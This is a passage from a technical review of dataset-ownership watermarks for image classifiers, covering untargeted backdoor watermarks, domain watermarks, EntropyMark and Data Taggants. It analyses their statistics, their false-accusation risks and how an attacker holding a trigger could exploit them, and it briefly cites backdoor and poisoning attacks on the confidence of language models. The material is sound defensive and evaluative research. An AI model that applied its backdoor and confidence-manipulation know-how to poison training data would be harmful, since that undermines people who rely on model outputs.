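The success rates on ImageNet also include ordinary mistakes, because the model gets about four in ten images wrong without any trigger. Among images it otherwise classifies correctly, the trigger causes errors on 82.61% for the poisoned-label version and 60.00% for the clean-label one. By the same measure, the triggers of the targeted clean-label attacks changed only 2% to 3% of answers, so the scatter that puts their D_p above 1 here must come mostly from the model's ordinary mistakes.

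Permitted users pay a price on ordinary images as well. The clean-label version lowered benign accuracy by 5.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7.7 on ImageNet, compared with 1.9 and 4.7 for the poisoned-label version. Guo and colleagues found a similar accuracy for the clean-label version on CIFAR-10, 86.32%, as an average over five runs. In those runs the model misclassified 84.52% of stamped images with the poisoned-label version and 89.06% with the clean-label one. (Yiming Li is also an author of that paper, so this was not an independent check.)

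### The ownership test and its margin

For an untargeted watermark, the paired test checks whether the stamp lowers the probability of the true class by more than the margin τ. Li and colleagues used only images that the suspect model classified correctly without the stamp, since a weak model's ordinary errors would obscure the stamp's effect. They sent 100 images to each CIFAR-10 model and 30 to each ImageNet model, with τ set to 0.25.

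The table shows the average drop in the true class's probability, followed by the p-value. The first case is an unwatermarked model. The second is a watermarked model that the owner queries with a different trigger from the one in the model's training data, as could happen if its developer had used someone else's marked data. Only the third case is a real infringement.

| Version and dataset | Unwatermarked model | Wrong trigger | Right trigger |
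|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned-label, CIFAR-10 | 0.00; p = 1.00 | −0.03; p = 1.00 | 0.76; p ≈ 10⁻³⁶ |
| Poisoned-label, ImageNet | 0.02; p = 1.00 | 0.13; p = 0.97 | 0.80; p ≈ 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Clean-label, CIFAR-10 | 0.02; p = 1.00 | 0.19; p = 0.97 | 0.61; p ≈ 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Clean-label, ImageNet | 0.14; p = 0.96 | 0.06; p = 1.00 | 0.48; p = 0.003 |

At this margin, the test is correct in all twelve cases. It also works with few queries. On CIFAR-10, 20 images gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁷ for the poisoned-label version and 10⁻³ for the clean-label one.

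The verdicts depend on the margin, especially for the clean-label version. On CIFAR-10, its wrong-trigger test produced the false accusation described earlier, which disappears only when the margin reaches 0.15 (p = 0.13). The poisoned-label version raised no false alarm on CIFAR-10 even with a margin of zero. Its model learned to react to the exact square it saw in training. The clean-label model never saw the square and seems to have learned a less specific response, which other patterns can partly trigger.

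On ImageNet, the clean-label test comes close to flagging a model that was never trained on marked data. The stamp lowered the true class's probability by 0.14 in that model, perhaps because it covers part of a small picture. The reported p-value and the 30 queries imply a p-value of about 0.02 at a margin of zero, low enough to accuse the developer at the usual 5% level. A very cautious margin makes this less likely but can miss real use of the marked data. By the same calculation, the model trained on that data would have had a p-value of about 0.15 at a margin of 0.4, too high for an accusation.

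The method includes no rule for choosing a τ that balances these errors on a new dataset. An owner can train unwatermarked models and measure how much the stamp affects them, but a suspect's model may have a different design and react differently. *Data Taggants* (2025), which proposes a watermark without a backdoor, names the lack of a guarantee against false positives as the most important weakness of earlier methods.

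### What an attacker can still do

How much scattering helps depends on what the attacker wants. Someone trying to pass a face-recognition gate as a particular colleague needs the model to identify them as that colleague. With a targeted watermark, this would happen whenever that colleague is the target class. With the poisoned-label untargeted version, it would happen about one time in ten if ten people are enrolled, and almost never if thousands are.

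Even this attacker can improve the odds by trying again. If each new photograph had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 65% of the time. A system that locks after a few failures removes most of that advantage, but one that sorts thousands of uploaded pictures a day usually has no such limit. The clean-label version protects less even on the first attempt, because its errors concentrate on a few classes.

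Scattering the wrong answers barely hinders an attacker who only wants to avoid recognition. In the earlier example of the driver-assistance company, an attacker with the trigger could no longer choose to make the system read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. But the system would still usually miss the stop sign, and which wrong sign it reports makes little difference to the driver. On CIFAR-10, the trigger made the poisoned-label model misclassify 92.51% of the images it otherwise gets right, and the clean-label model 87.56%, compared with 100% for BadNets.

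The figures are lower on the 50-class ImageNet subset, at 82.61% and 60.00%. The clean-label version's lower rate makes it somewhat safer, but only because its watermark is weaker, so an owner who strengthened the watermark would also make the attack more effective.

In their results, Li and colleagues say that nobody can use the watermark to determine a model's predictions, and that it "therefore is harmless". They are more careful in their discussion of social effects, where they say that attackers could misuse the method, that no effective defence exists yet, and that it "has minor threats" compared with targeted backdoors. The second description fits their evidence better, although "minor" understates the threat from an attacker who only needs the model to be wrong.

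To avoid the remaining threat, they advise training only on data from trusted sources. That helps against a stranger who plants an untargeted backdoor in a dataset, but it doesn't help a permitted user, whose trusted source is the owner who planted the watermark.

In their 2025 survey, Li and colleagues say the design reduces the risk of targeted attacks. They add that backdoor watermarks inherently cause misclassifications, which is in line with Guo and colleagues' objection.

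## Domain watermarks: making the model right where others are wrong

Scattering a backdoor's errors makes them less useful to an attacker, but the owner still needs the model to make them. Guo and colleagues conclude that no backdoor watermark can be truly harmless, and they propose identifying the model by its correct predictions instead. Their watermarked model correctly classifies certain strange-looking images that other models get wrong, which lets the owner recognize it.

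### Errors as evidence

A backdoor watermark provides evidence of ownership when the suspect model misclassifies an easy image that carries the trigger. A subtler trigger or more varied wrong answers would still require the model to make mistakes, so Guo and colleagues regard the harm as a limitation that no backdoor design can remove. They grant that random errors do less damage than chosen ones.

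The argument shows that the harm can't be zero, but not how large it has to be. Because the paired test can detect a fairly weak watermark, a designer could use one that does much less damage than a typical backdoor. The argument also assumes that the owner looks for a changed prediction, so it doesn't cover a watermark that shifts the model's probabilities without changing its prediction.

A domain watermark starts with an image that is hard to classify. A domain is a particular way of depicting the same classes. Photographs and pencil sketches of dogs belong to different domains, and a network trained on the photographs often fails on the sketches. The owner builds a secret domain that is even harder than the sketches, then alters the dataset so that models trained on it can classify images from that domain.

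Suppose the owner runs a photograph of a ship through a secret filter. A model trained on the original CIFAR-10 may classify the result as a frog, while the watermarked model still classifies it as a ship. An attacker who stole the filter and used it to disguise ships would therefore succeed less often against the watermarked model than against an ordinary one.

### Harmful degree and relative harmful degree

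To compare the two approaches, Guo and colleagues define the harmful degree as the share of verification samples that the watermarked model misclassifies. For N verification samples x̂ᵢ with true classes yᵢ, it is

H = (1/N) · Σ 1{Ĉ(x̂ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ},

where Ĉ is the watermarked model and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The relative harmful degree subtracts the errors that an unwatermarked model C makes on the same samples:

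Ĥ = H − (1/N) · Σ 1{C(x̂ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ}.

On CIFAR-10, a model with the BadNets watermark misclassifies every stamped image, and an unwatermarked model misclassifies about 9% of them, so H is 1.00 and Ĥ is 0.91. On the domain watermark's verification samples, the watermarked model misclassifies about 10% and the unwatermarked model about 87%, so H is 0.10 and Ĥ is −0.77.

The relative measure better isolates what the watermark changed, but its sign follows almost directly from the design, because a working backdoor watermark adds errors on the verification samples while a working domain watermark removes them. A negative Ĥ confirms that the model learned the domain but gives little information about its behavior on any other input.

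### Generating a domain that models find hard

The owner first trains a generator, a small network that redraws images. It passes each image through four filters of different sizes, shifts the mean and spread of each result by learned amounts, turns each result back into an image, and blends the four images with random weights. Each new draw of weights gives a different domain.

The generator has to make images hard for an ordinary model without destroying what they depict. For the first aim, Guo and colleagues minimise the mutual information between an image's features before and after redrawing. Features are the numbers a network computes just before it chooses a class. With z for the plain image's features and ẑ for the redrawn image's, the mutual information is

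I(z; ẑ) = the average of ln( p(ẑ | z) / p(ẑ) ),

which measures how much one reveals about the other. Take a single yes-or-no feature, such as a pointed bow, that half of the plain images have. If redrawing always preserves it, the mutual information is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If the redrawn image has the feature half the time regardless of the original, the mutual information is 0, and whatever the network learned about bows no longer helps it.

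This quantity is impractical to compute exactly for a real network, so Guo and colleagues minimise an approximate upper bound on it. The bound is based on how much better a plain image's features predict the features of its own redrawn version than those of another image's redrawn version.

For the second aim, a penalty, L_c, discourages the generator from distorting class content. It compares the average features of the plain and redrawn images in each class. The generator minimises I + 0.1 · L_c, where I is the mutual information. A stand-in classifier trains on both plain and redrawn images to raise I again. The two take turns for 100 rounds, so the generator can't rely on a style change that the classifier quickly learns to ignore.

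These aims conflict. With ten equally common classes, if the class could be determined perfectly from the features of each version, the mutual information between the two sets of features could not fall below ln 10 ≈ 2.30. Guo and colleagues describe the finished images as "not natural and very special", and they do not report checking whether people can still tell what the images show.

The theory behind this step is weaker than it looks. It relies on an earlier result that puts a ceiling on a model's error rate in a new domain:

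domain error ≤ plain error − 4 · I + 4 · (entropy of the labels) + ½ · (distance between the two sets of features).

Lowering I raises the ceiling on the error rate but does not necessarily raise the error rate itself. With ten equally common classes and an I of 0, the ceiling is above 9, although no error rate can exceed 1.

Experiments give good evidence that the domain is hard. Unwatermarked models correctly classified 13.1% of the domain images on CIFAR-10 and 9.5% on STL-10, another ten-class dataset with larger images. Random guessing would get 10% on both. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the models got 6.0% right, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

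### Teaching the domain through ordinary-looking images

The owner could simply put some redrawn images into the dataset with their true labels, but they would stand out. Guo and colleagues use gradient matching to get a similar effect from faint changes to ordinary images. They choose the changes so that the finished model has the lowest possible value of

(loss on the secret domain) − 0.3 · min(loss on other domains, λ₄),

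where the loss measures how wrong the model's probabilities are.

The second term rewards the model for failing on other strange domains, which the owner creates by drawing new blending weights. This is meant to keep the watermark specific, because a model that handled strange images in general would pass the test for any owner's secret domain. The reward is capped at λ₄, an unwatermarked model's loss on those other domains, so it stops growing once the watermarked model does as badly on them as an ordinary one.

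The procedure is otherwise the same as for the clean-label untargeted watermark, including the five rounds of matching and retraining. The gradient to match now comes from redrawn images instead of stamped ones, and the owner alters images from only one class. No pixel changes by more than 16 of 256 brightness levels, and the stand-in model is a ResNet-18.

Guo and colleagues set the watermarking rate at 10% and report that even 1% gave a usable watermark with almost no change in benign accuracy.

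They support the step with a theorem about models trained on both plain and domain images. The theorem's bound on the domain error tightens as either set grows. But it does not apply directly to the released dataset, which contains no domain images, only plain ones whose gradients approximate those of domain images.

In practice, the imitation works well even when the model trained on the altered images differs from the network used to craft them. Each of four networks (two ResNets and two VGGs) was used to craft a set of altered CIFAR-10 images, and all four were trained on each set. Across the sixteen combinations, the watermarked models classified between 89.0% and 92.4% of the domain images correctly.

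### An ownership test that looks for success

The paired test now runs in the opposite direction. Write d for the drop in the true class's probability from the plain image to its redrawn version. An unwatermarked model shows a large drop, a watermarked one hardly any. With m images and a standard deviation s, the owner computes

t = (τ − mean of d) / (s / √m)

and claims infringement if the drop is significantly smaller than the margin τ. In the backdoor tests, a larger margin protects innocent developers. Here it exposes them, because more models stay below it.

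Guo and colleagues used 100 images and a margin of 0.25. The table gives the average drop, followed by the p-value. The middle case is a model whose training data carried a watermark from a different secret domain.

| Dataset | Unwatermarked model | Wrong domain | Right domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.80; p = 1.00 | 0.79; p = 1.00 | 0.04; p ≈ 10⁻⁵⁴ |
| STL-10 | 0.78; p = 0.98 | 0.68; p = 0.95 | 0.04; p ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶ |
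| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.67; p = 1.00 | 0.50; p = 0.90 | 0.10; p ≈ 10⁻⁶ |

The test is correct in all nine cases. (With 100 images, drops of 0.50 and 0.68 should give p-values even closer to 1 than the reported 0.90 and 0.95. Those figures may be averages over several runs.)

How well must a model do on the secret domain before the owner can catch it? Guo and colleagues give a condition much like the one for backdoors:

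√(m − 1) · (V − η + τ) > t* · √(V − V²),

where V is the share of domain images the model classifies correctly and t* is the critical value. They define η as a floor under the true class's probability on plain images. The proof needs a ceiling instead, because a higher starting probability leaves room for a larger drop.

The slip matters little if the owner follows the paper's advice and queries the suspect model only with images it classifies with high confidence. The floor and ceiling are then both close to 1. With η set to 1, 100 images and a 5% significance level, V must be at least about 82%. The CIFAR-10 model is comfortably above this at 90%. The Tiny-ImageNet model reaches only 58%, and the test presumably succeeded there because the model was also less confident about the plain images.

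Choosing images that the model classifies confidently also prevents one kind of false accusation. If a poor model gives the true class a probability of only 0.2 on plain images, that probability can't drop by more than 0.2, so a test with a margin of 0.25 would flag the model even if it had not been trained on the dataset.

### Results on three datasets

Guo and colleagues compared their watermark with the two untargeted versions and five targeted ones. They used a VGG network for CIFAR-10 and ResNets for the other two datasets.

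| Watermark | CIFAR-10, H | CIFAR-10, Ĥ | STL-10, H | STL-10, Ĥ | Tiny-ImageNet, H | Tiny-ImageNet, Ĥ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Blended | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| WaNet | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Untargeted, poisoned-label | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Label-consistent | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
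| *Sleeper Agent* | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Untargeted, clean-label | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| **Domain watermark** | 0.10 | −0.77 | 0.18 | −0.73 | 0.42 | −0.52 |

Permitted users lose little accuracy on ordinary images. Benign accuracy fell from 91.89% to 90.86% on CIFAR-10, from 85.61% to 84.58% on STL-10 and from 60.13% to 59.10% on Tiny-ImageNet. It is an odd coincidence that all three drops are exactly 1.03 percentage points.

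The harmful degree of 0.42 on Tiny-ImageNet is much higher than 0.10 mostly because the dataset is difficult. The same model gets about 41% of ordinary test images wrong, so it does almost as well on the secret domain as on normal photographs. Guo and colleagues say that benign accuracy limits how well their watermark can work, and call this an unavoidable drawback of harmlessness.

Their tables mark results as harmful if H is above 0.5 and Ĥ is above 0. They give no reason for choosing 0.5, and the domain watermark does not always stay below it. They also trained models with L2D, a method that prepares networks for unfamiliar domains by showing them varied styles during training. H was then 0.14 on CIFAR-10 (the paper prints it with a stray minus sign) and 0.58 on Tiny-ImageNet.

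However, that model's benign accuracy was only 48.63%, so even ordinary test images would have exceeded the cut-off. Its Ĥ was still −0.26. A fixed limit on H can't distinguish damage done by a watermark from the difficulty of the data, and a weak backdoor could stay under the limit. A targeted watermark that succeeds on 40% of stamped images would have an H of about 0.4 if the model classified the rest correctly.

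A later test on CIFAR-10 gave a weaker result. In *DATABench*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on the watermarked data and made no attempt to remove the watermark. The model classified only 67.2% of the domain images correctly, which corresponds to an H of about 0.33. Its benign accuracy was 86.87%, against 87.58% for an unwatermarked model, so benign accuracy can't explain the shortfall.

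The figure may be lower partly because they used only 70% of the training images as the protected dataset. Even so, 67.2% is well below the 82% that the owner needs when the suspect model is confident about the plain images, so the paired test, with a margin of 0.25, could clear a guilty developer. Junfeng Guo and Yiming Li, who were lead authors on the original paper, also worked on this one, so the lower figure did not come from hostile critics.

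### Innocent models that generalise well

A domain watermark treats a model as suspicious when it correctly classifies images that other models get wrong, so an innocent model can look more suspicious as it improves. With a backdoor watermark, improvement makes an innocent model look less suspicious because it makes fewer mistakes on stamped images. Guo and colleagues discuss this problem in an appendix and admit that they can't rule out a false accusation.

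Their main reply is that outsiders don't know the domain and the number of possible domains is enormous, so an innocent developer is very unlikely to collect or create similar enough images by accident. They add that the test requires a model to succeed on many images, and that no existing model generalises to unfamiliar domains as well as people do.

They also tested innocent models that should generalise better than usual. Some were trained on images with random flips, rotations, distortions and colour shifts. This raised accuracy on the domain images from 13% to 30% on CIFAR-10 but left it at 6% on Tiny-ImageNet, and the p-value was 1.00 on both. Others were trained with L2D. Their average probability drops were 0.60 on CIFAR-10 and 0.53 on Tiny-ImageNet, still far above the margin, with p-values of 0.71 and 0.95.

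None of these models came close to being accused, but the test was mild. Routine changes to the training images more than doubled accuracy on the secret CIFAR-10 domain. The tested networks were also small and trained on small datasets. Many developers now start from models pretrained on huge, varied image collections, and these models usually handle changes of style better. The argument that no model generalises like a person also weakens as models improve.

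*Data Taggants* raises a related objection to the statistics of earlier black-box watermarks, including this one. There is no proof that an honest model satisfies the null hypothesis, which here means that its probability drops by at least the margin. The choice of margin also lacks support. The experiments by Guo and colleagues give some evidence on whether honest models satisfy the null hypothesis, but only for the kinds of model they trained.

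Making the redrawn images recognisable strengthens the claim that the watermark is harmless, but it weakens the evidence of ownership. If a person can still see a ship in an image, a good enough model will also classify it as a ship, so the test will eventually flag an innocent model. If nobody can see a ship, innocent models are fairly safe, but "ship" is then just the owner's label for a meaningless picture, and teaching a model to give that answer doesn't correct a mistake.

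In a further reply, Guo and colleagues imagine an official body that registers every commercial model together with its training data. After a positive test, its staff would inspect the data, and a dataset owner who had made a false accusation would have to pay the developer. This would limit the damage from a mistaken test, but it would also make the watermark much less necessary, because the inspectors could search the registered data for copied images whether or not the images were watermarked.

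### Harm beyond the owner's queries

A permitted user's model will be run on many images that no owner or attacker chose. The harmful degree does not count errors on these images, but those errors are worth measuring because the training objective rewards failure on other unfamiliar domains.

Guo and colleagues measured accuracy on such domains before and after watermarking. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 15.1% to 10.3%, about the level of random guessing, and on STL-10 it fell from 16.0% to 11.6%. On Tiny-ImageNet it rose from 12.6% to 15.4%. For three further CIFAR-10 watermarks, each with its own secret domain, accuracy rose slightly in two cases and fell from 18.4% to 14.9% in the other.

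The losses are therefore small and inconsistent, and they occur where the unwatermarked model was already nearly useless. But all these domains came from the same kind of generator. A company that trains on a watermarked traffic-sign dataset would care much more about fog, worn paint or a different camera. The published tests don't cover such changes, so they can't show whether the penalty on strange images makes a model slightly worse at handling them.

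The altered images all come from a single class, which raises a more serious question. In their appendix, Guo and colleagues call this class the target label and say that using only one makes the optimisation more effective. If the class is "airplane", every altered image in the dataset carries that label, and a model could pass the owner's test in two ways. It might learn to recognise what redrawn images depict, or it might learn that the strange style means "airplane". In the second case, it would also label a redrawn frog "airplane", and the watermark would be a targeted backdoor with the generator's style as its trigger.

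If the verification samples are all airplanes too, the harmful degree can't be used to distinguish these cases. A model that labelled every redrawn image "airplane" would score a perfect 0. Two details suggest that the samples do come from one class. In a plot of the model's features, the domain images all belong to the target class. For Tiny-ImageNet, Guo and colleagues added 50 training images to the verification set because the validation data has only 50 images per class. They would not have needed to do this if they had drawn 100 images from across all 200 classes.

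Other details suggest otherwise. The paper's formula for the loss on the secret domain averages over the whole dataset with the true labels, which would penalise the shortcut. On Tiny-ImageNet, the altered images can't all come from a single class, because each class has 500 training images and altering 10% of the dataset means altering 10,000, which would take at least twenty classes. On CIFAR-10, one class makes up exactly 10% of the dataset, so an owner using only that class would have to alter every image in it.

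A simple experiment could settle the matter by redrawing images from all the other classes and counting how many the watermarked model assigns to the target class. Guo and colleagues report no such count. They ran Neural Cleanse, a backdoor detector that searches for a small pattern that pushes images into one class, and it found nothing unusual about the target class. That is some evidence against an ordinary backdoor, but the detector might miss the generator's effect because the generator changes the whole picture.

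Later work has generally accepted that the domain watermark is harmless. A 2025 survey by Li and colleagues describes it as a harmless alternative to backdoors, and Shao and colleagues call it "inherently harmless" because it does not deliberately cause misclassification. But an accidental shortcut would be just as useful to an attacker as a deliberate one. A larger comparison, *DWBench* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026), tested 25 watermarks for image datasets, including the poisoned-label untargeted one, but it left out the domain watermark and so could not check it for such a shortcut.

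## EntropyMark: changing the model's confidence but not its answer

The domain watermark replaces wrong answers with right ones, but the owner still needs the model's answers to change. Sun and colleagues object that such changes make a dataset less useful. Their objection is fair for watermarks that cause scattered errors, but weaker for the domain watermark, which mostly corrects predictions on images that no ordinary user would submit. Their own method, *EntropyMark*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025, is meant to make the watermarked model more confident on triggered images without changing its answers.

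*On the Weaknesses of Backdoor-based Model Watermarks* (2024) argues that a predicted label has to carry both the answer and the mark, so the mark is either easy to erase or reduces accuracy. The argument concerns watermarks that developers plant in their own models, but a dataset owner faces the same limit. A full list of probabilities can hold more information than the label alone, which is a theoretical reason to put the mark there.

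*Evading Data Provenance in Deep Neural Networks* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) groups several earlier methods together because they adjust a model's confidence without causing misclassification. Radioactive Data, for instance, makes faint optimised changes to training images, and Isotope blends outside features into them. EntropyMark pursues the same aim using techniques from clean-label backdoors.

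### Lower entropy with the same top class

Suppose a toy model with three classes is given a photograph of an airplane and assigns probabilities of 0.70 to "airplane", 0.20 to "bird" and 0.10 to "ship". The entropy is 0.80. When the owner adds the trigger, the probabilities become 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, and the entropy falls to 0.39, but the model still answers "airplane". EntropyMark lowers entropy on triggered images in this way, whereas the untargeted watermark raises it.

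Entropy doesn't depend on which class gets the highest probability. If the 0.90 had gone to "bird", the entropy would still be 0.39, so low entropy alone can't show that the model's answer stayed the same. Sun and colleagues therefore also use two prediction-consistency indices, C_b for the original dataset and C_w for a version in which every image carries the watermark.

### Tuning a generator instead of single images

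The earlier clean-label designs adjust the pixels of each chosen image directly. Sun and colleagues instead train a generator and tune it so that its changes teach the model to be more confident. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Pre-train the generator to hide a short code in a picture so that a second network can read it back. Penalties on visible differences keep the change faint. The settings come from StegaStamp, an earlier system for hiding data in images.
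2. Pick some training images at random and pass them through the generator, keeping their true labels.
3. Train a stand-in model on the resulting dataset for 100 epochs (passes through the data).
4. Stamp a black-and-white square of 8 by 8 pixels, at random positions, on images from one source class. Compute the gradient that would teach the stand-in model the desired behaviour on them.
5. Tune the generator for another 100 epochs by gradient matching, so that training on the altered images pushes the weights in nearly that direction. The loss in this step is the dispersion loss, and a weight β (beta) sets how strongly it acts on the model's confidence.
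6. Revise the selection of images, mark the new selection with the tuned generator, and return to step 3.

Two rounds are enough in their experiments. The owner then marks the dataset a final time and releases it. As with the clean-label untargeted watermark, the visible square appears only in the owner's queries. The largest change to a pixel in the released images is about 25 of 256 brightness levels, more than the limit of 16 that Guo and colleagues set for the domain watermark.

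All the stamped images in step 4 come from class 0 ("airplane" in CIFAR-10), so a model could learn that the square means "airplane", the same kind of shortcut as with the domain watermark. The ownership test can't reveal this because it uses only airplanes. A high C_w would not rule it out either if, as the definitions suggest, that index covers images with the generator's faint changes and not images with the square.

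### A test for a very small change

The owner compares each test image with its stamped copy, as in the other designs, but measures entropy instead of the probability of one class. The null hypothesis is that the stamp lowers entropy by no more than a margin τ. Sun and colleagues set τ to 0.005 on CIFAR-10 and to −0.002 on a 12-class subset of ImageNet.

These margins are tiny. If a ten-class model gives its top class a probability of 99.00% and spreads the rest evenly, raising that probability to 99.07% lowers the entropy by 0.005. The untargeted and domain watermarks used a margin of 0.25 in probability.

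The negative margin on the ImageNet subset is stranger. Read in the same way, it would let an owner accuse a developer whose model became very slightly less confident on images with the trigger. This might be justified if the square, which hides part of a small picture, makes an unwatermarked model noticeably less confident. A model whose confidence held steady would then stand out, but it would not show the increase in confidence that the design is meant to produce.

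The supplement to *EntropyMark* gives results for the same three cases as the tests of the untargeted watermark. Its column headings name only the cases, but its text discusses the "p-value gaps" between them, so the figures are p-values. The table shows those for CIFAR-10. An owner needs a low value in the first column and high values in the other two.

| Setting | Watermarked model | Unwatermarked model | Different trigger |
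|---|---|---|---|
| Default (β = 2, 8-by-8 square) | 0.0017 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Weaker dispersion loss (β = 1) | 0.9994 | 1.0000 | 0.9989 |
| Stronger dispersion loss (β = 3) | 0.0285 | 1.0000 | 0.9940 |
| 2-by-2 square | 0.2104 | 1.0000 | 0.9948 |
| Centre cropping in training | 0.1651 | 1.0000 | 0.7537 |
| Random cropping in training | 0.4933 | 0.6059 | 0.7213 |
| Adaptive training | 0.3323 | 1.0000 | 0.9934 |
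| Stronger adaptive training | 0.4293 | 1.0000 | 0.6285 |

The test never flags an unwatermarked model here, but at the usual 5% level it detects the watermarked model in only two of eight settings. Sun and colleagues acknowledge the failure at β = 1, where the loss hardly affects confidence, but describe the other failures as successes. They write that the 2-by-2 square achieves "effective verification" and that the gap between the p-values grows as the square shrinks. In their own results, the gap between the watermarked and unwatermarked models falls from about 1.00 to 0.79.

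They seem to reason that the watermarked model still has the lowest p-value in each row. That comparison doesn't help in a dispute, where the owner has one suspect model and one p-value. A p-value of 0.33 is far too high to support an accusation.

Lowering the margin τ might make some of these tests work. Under adaptive training, the unwatermarked model's p-value is 1.0000, so the owner may be able to reduce τ without wrongly flagging that model. But the owner must fix τ before seeing the result and doesn't know how the suspect trained the model. With random cropping, a better margin would hardly help, because the two p-values, 0.4933 and 0.6059, correspond to t-values of about 0.02 and −0.27, a difference well within chance. Random cropping is a routine step in training image classifiers, so an infringer could escape the test without knowing about the watermark.

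Adaptive training is a deliberate countermeasure that adds a penalty for low entropy to the training loss. It reduced benign accuracy by only 0.45 percentage points, or 0.35 in the stronger version. Developers sometimes discourage overconfidence for innocent reasons too, because doing so can help a model generalise.

Even the default result is modest. The owner used all 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images of the source class. If the test is the usual paired t-test, a p-value of 0.0017 implies that the average fall in entropy exceeded the margin by only about 0.09 standard deviations. With the 100 images that the untargeted and domain watermarks needed, an effect of that size would give a p-value of about 0.18. An owner would need more than 300 queries to get below 0.05.

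The watermark success rate is a poor guide to whether the test works. The supplement doesn't define the rate, and its meaning isn't obvious for a watermark that should leave answers unchanged. The rate was slightly higher at β = 1 (83.02%), where the test failed completely, than in the default setting (82.47%). It was highest (89.54%) under adaptive training, where the test also failed.

Sun and colleagues list the limited reliability among their method's weaknesses and concede that most poisoned-label watermarks separate the cases better. They add that the result depends heavily on which verification samples the owner chooses, and that the owner needs the model's probabilities. In their comparison with earlier designs, the settings for the poisoned-label untargeted watermark puzzlingly include a target label of 0, although that design has no target label. If they used that setting, they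 compared EntropyMark with a targeted watermark.

EntropyMark's proof is weak largely because its signal is slight. A small rise in confidence is much less useful to an attacker than a backdoor's wrong answers, but ordinary variation in training can hide it. *HoneyImage* reports a similar trade-off between proof and data integrity among existing methods on four datasets. The trade-off isn't strict, since the domain watermark gave much stronger proof without deliberately planting errors. However, it did so by changing the model's answers, which EntropyMark is designed to avoid.

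It is also unclear whether permitted users' models stay accurate. The losses reported for adaptive training imply that an unwatermarked model reached 92.96% on CIFAR-10, while the default watermarked model reached 87.79%. A five-point loss would be much worse than the domain watermark's one-point loss. But the adaptively trained models also learned from watermarked data and still reached about 92.5%, so some other difference in training may explain most of the gap.

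### When confidence decides what happens next

Changing a model's confidence can cause harm even if its answer stays the same, because people and systems may act on the confidence score. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes systems in finance, healthcare, criminal justice and driving that abstain when a model is unsure. A common rule is to abstain when the highest class probability falls below a threshold, and a person may then make the decision.

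Suppose a clinic sends a chest x-ray to a radiologist whenever the model's top probability is below 0.95. The model wrongly labels a sick patient's scan "No Finding" with a probability of 0.80, so a radiologist looks at it and catches the mistake. If an attacker uses a trigger to raise the probability to 0.97, no radiologist checks the scan. The model gives the same wrong answer in both cases, so the harm wouldn't show up in a count of changed predictions.

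Whether EntropyMark's trigger makes a model easier to attack depends on how it affects images that the model gets wrong. The dataset owner wants the trigger to raise confidence in correct answers, but the model may simply learn to be more confident whenever the square appears. The average effect on CIFAR-10 seems small, which is somewhat reassuring, but an average can hide large changes on a few images. If a model is already certain about most airplanes, the trigger can barely lower its entropy on them, so much of the effect could fall on images the model is unsure about, where a confidence threshold matters.

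Research on other systems shows that the danger is real in principle. Rabanser and colleagues trained models to be less confident about chosen groups of inputs while keeping the answers accurate. A dishonest lender could use this to send certain applicants into endless reviews without ever rejecting them. They also proved that a network can be altered to shift its scores only within a chosen region of inputs. Their attack lowers confidence, but an attack that raised it would cause necessary reviews to be skipped. *Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024) presents a backdoor attack on the confidence of large language models and describes it as the first of its kind.

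A related watermark shows how hard it is to keep confidence scores from affecting decisions. In *StealthMark*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) watermark medical models that outline organs or tumours by shifting the probability of each pixel without changing the final outline. The model's developer plants this watermark, not the owner of a dataset. Verification fails if a service returns only the outline, but they argue that medical services often return the probabilities because clinicians need to adjust the threshold for different diagnoses. That is a good argument that verification is feasible, but it weakens the claim of harmlessness, because a shift that leaves the outline unchanged at one threshold may move it at another.

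Permitted users would struggle to detect planted overconfidence with ordinary checks. The usual measure is expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues use it to detect artificial uncertainty, but their method needs reference data from the affected region. For a watermark, those data would be images with the trigger, which permitted users don't have.

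Good calibration on ordinary inputs does not show that a model is well calibrated on manipulated ones. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) tested models that assign probabilities to possible actions, before and after an attacker poisoned the pages they worked from. Calibration error was low on the clean pages, but on the poisoned pages it ranged from 6.90% to 52.82% across eight combinations of model and attack, and exceeded 38% in six of them. Those attacks aimed to change the model's choice, so the figures are weak evidence of how large the error would be for EntropyMark.

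Nobody appears to have measured that error for a dataset watermark. The supplement to *EntropyMark* reports p-values, but not how much confidence rises or the calibration error on stamped images. Anyone with the trigger could easily measure the error by stamping test images from every class and counting how many wrong answers cross a typical confidence threshold, such as 95%, only when the square is present.

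## Data taggants and HoneyImage: watermarks without a trigger on ordinary images

To test for any of the watermarks described so far, the owner stamps or redraws an ordinary image. An attacker who has the same stamp or filter can do this to any picture. Two designs from 2025 remove that step. The owner instead sends the suspect model images of pure noise, in the case of data taggants, or images already in the dataset, in the case of HoneyImage.

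### Random images with random labels

*Data Taggants*, which Meta published in March 2025, presents the first design. The name comes from taggants, the markers that manufacturers add to materials to trace them.

The owner's secret is a set of keys, each an image of random pixels paired with a label drawn at random from the dataset's classes. The researchers used ImageNet-1k, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, so one noise image might be labeled "teapot" and another "goldfish". Noise has no correct label, so they expect that teaching the model to assign one will not cause errors on photographs.

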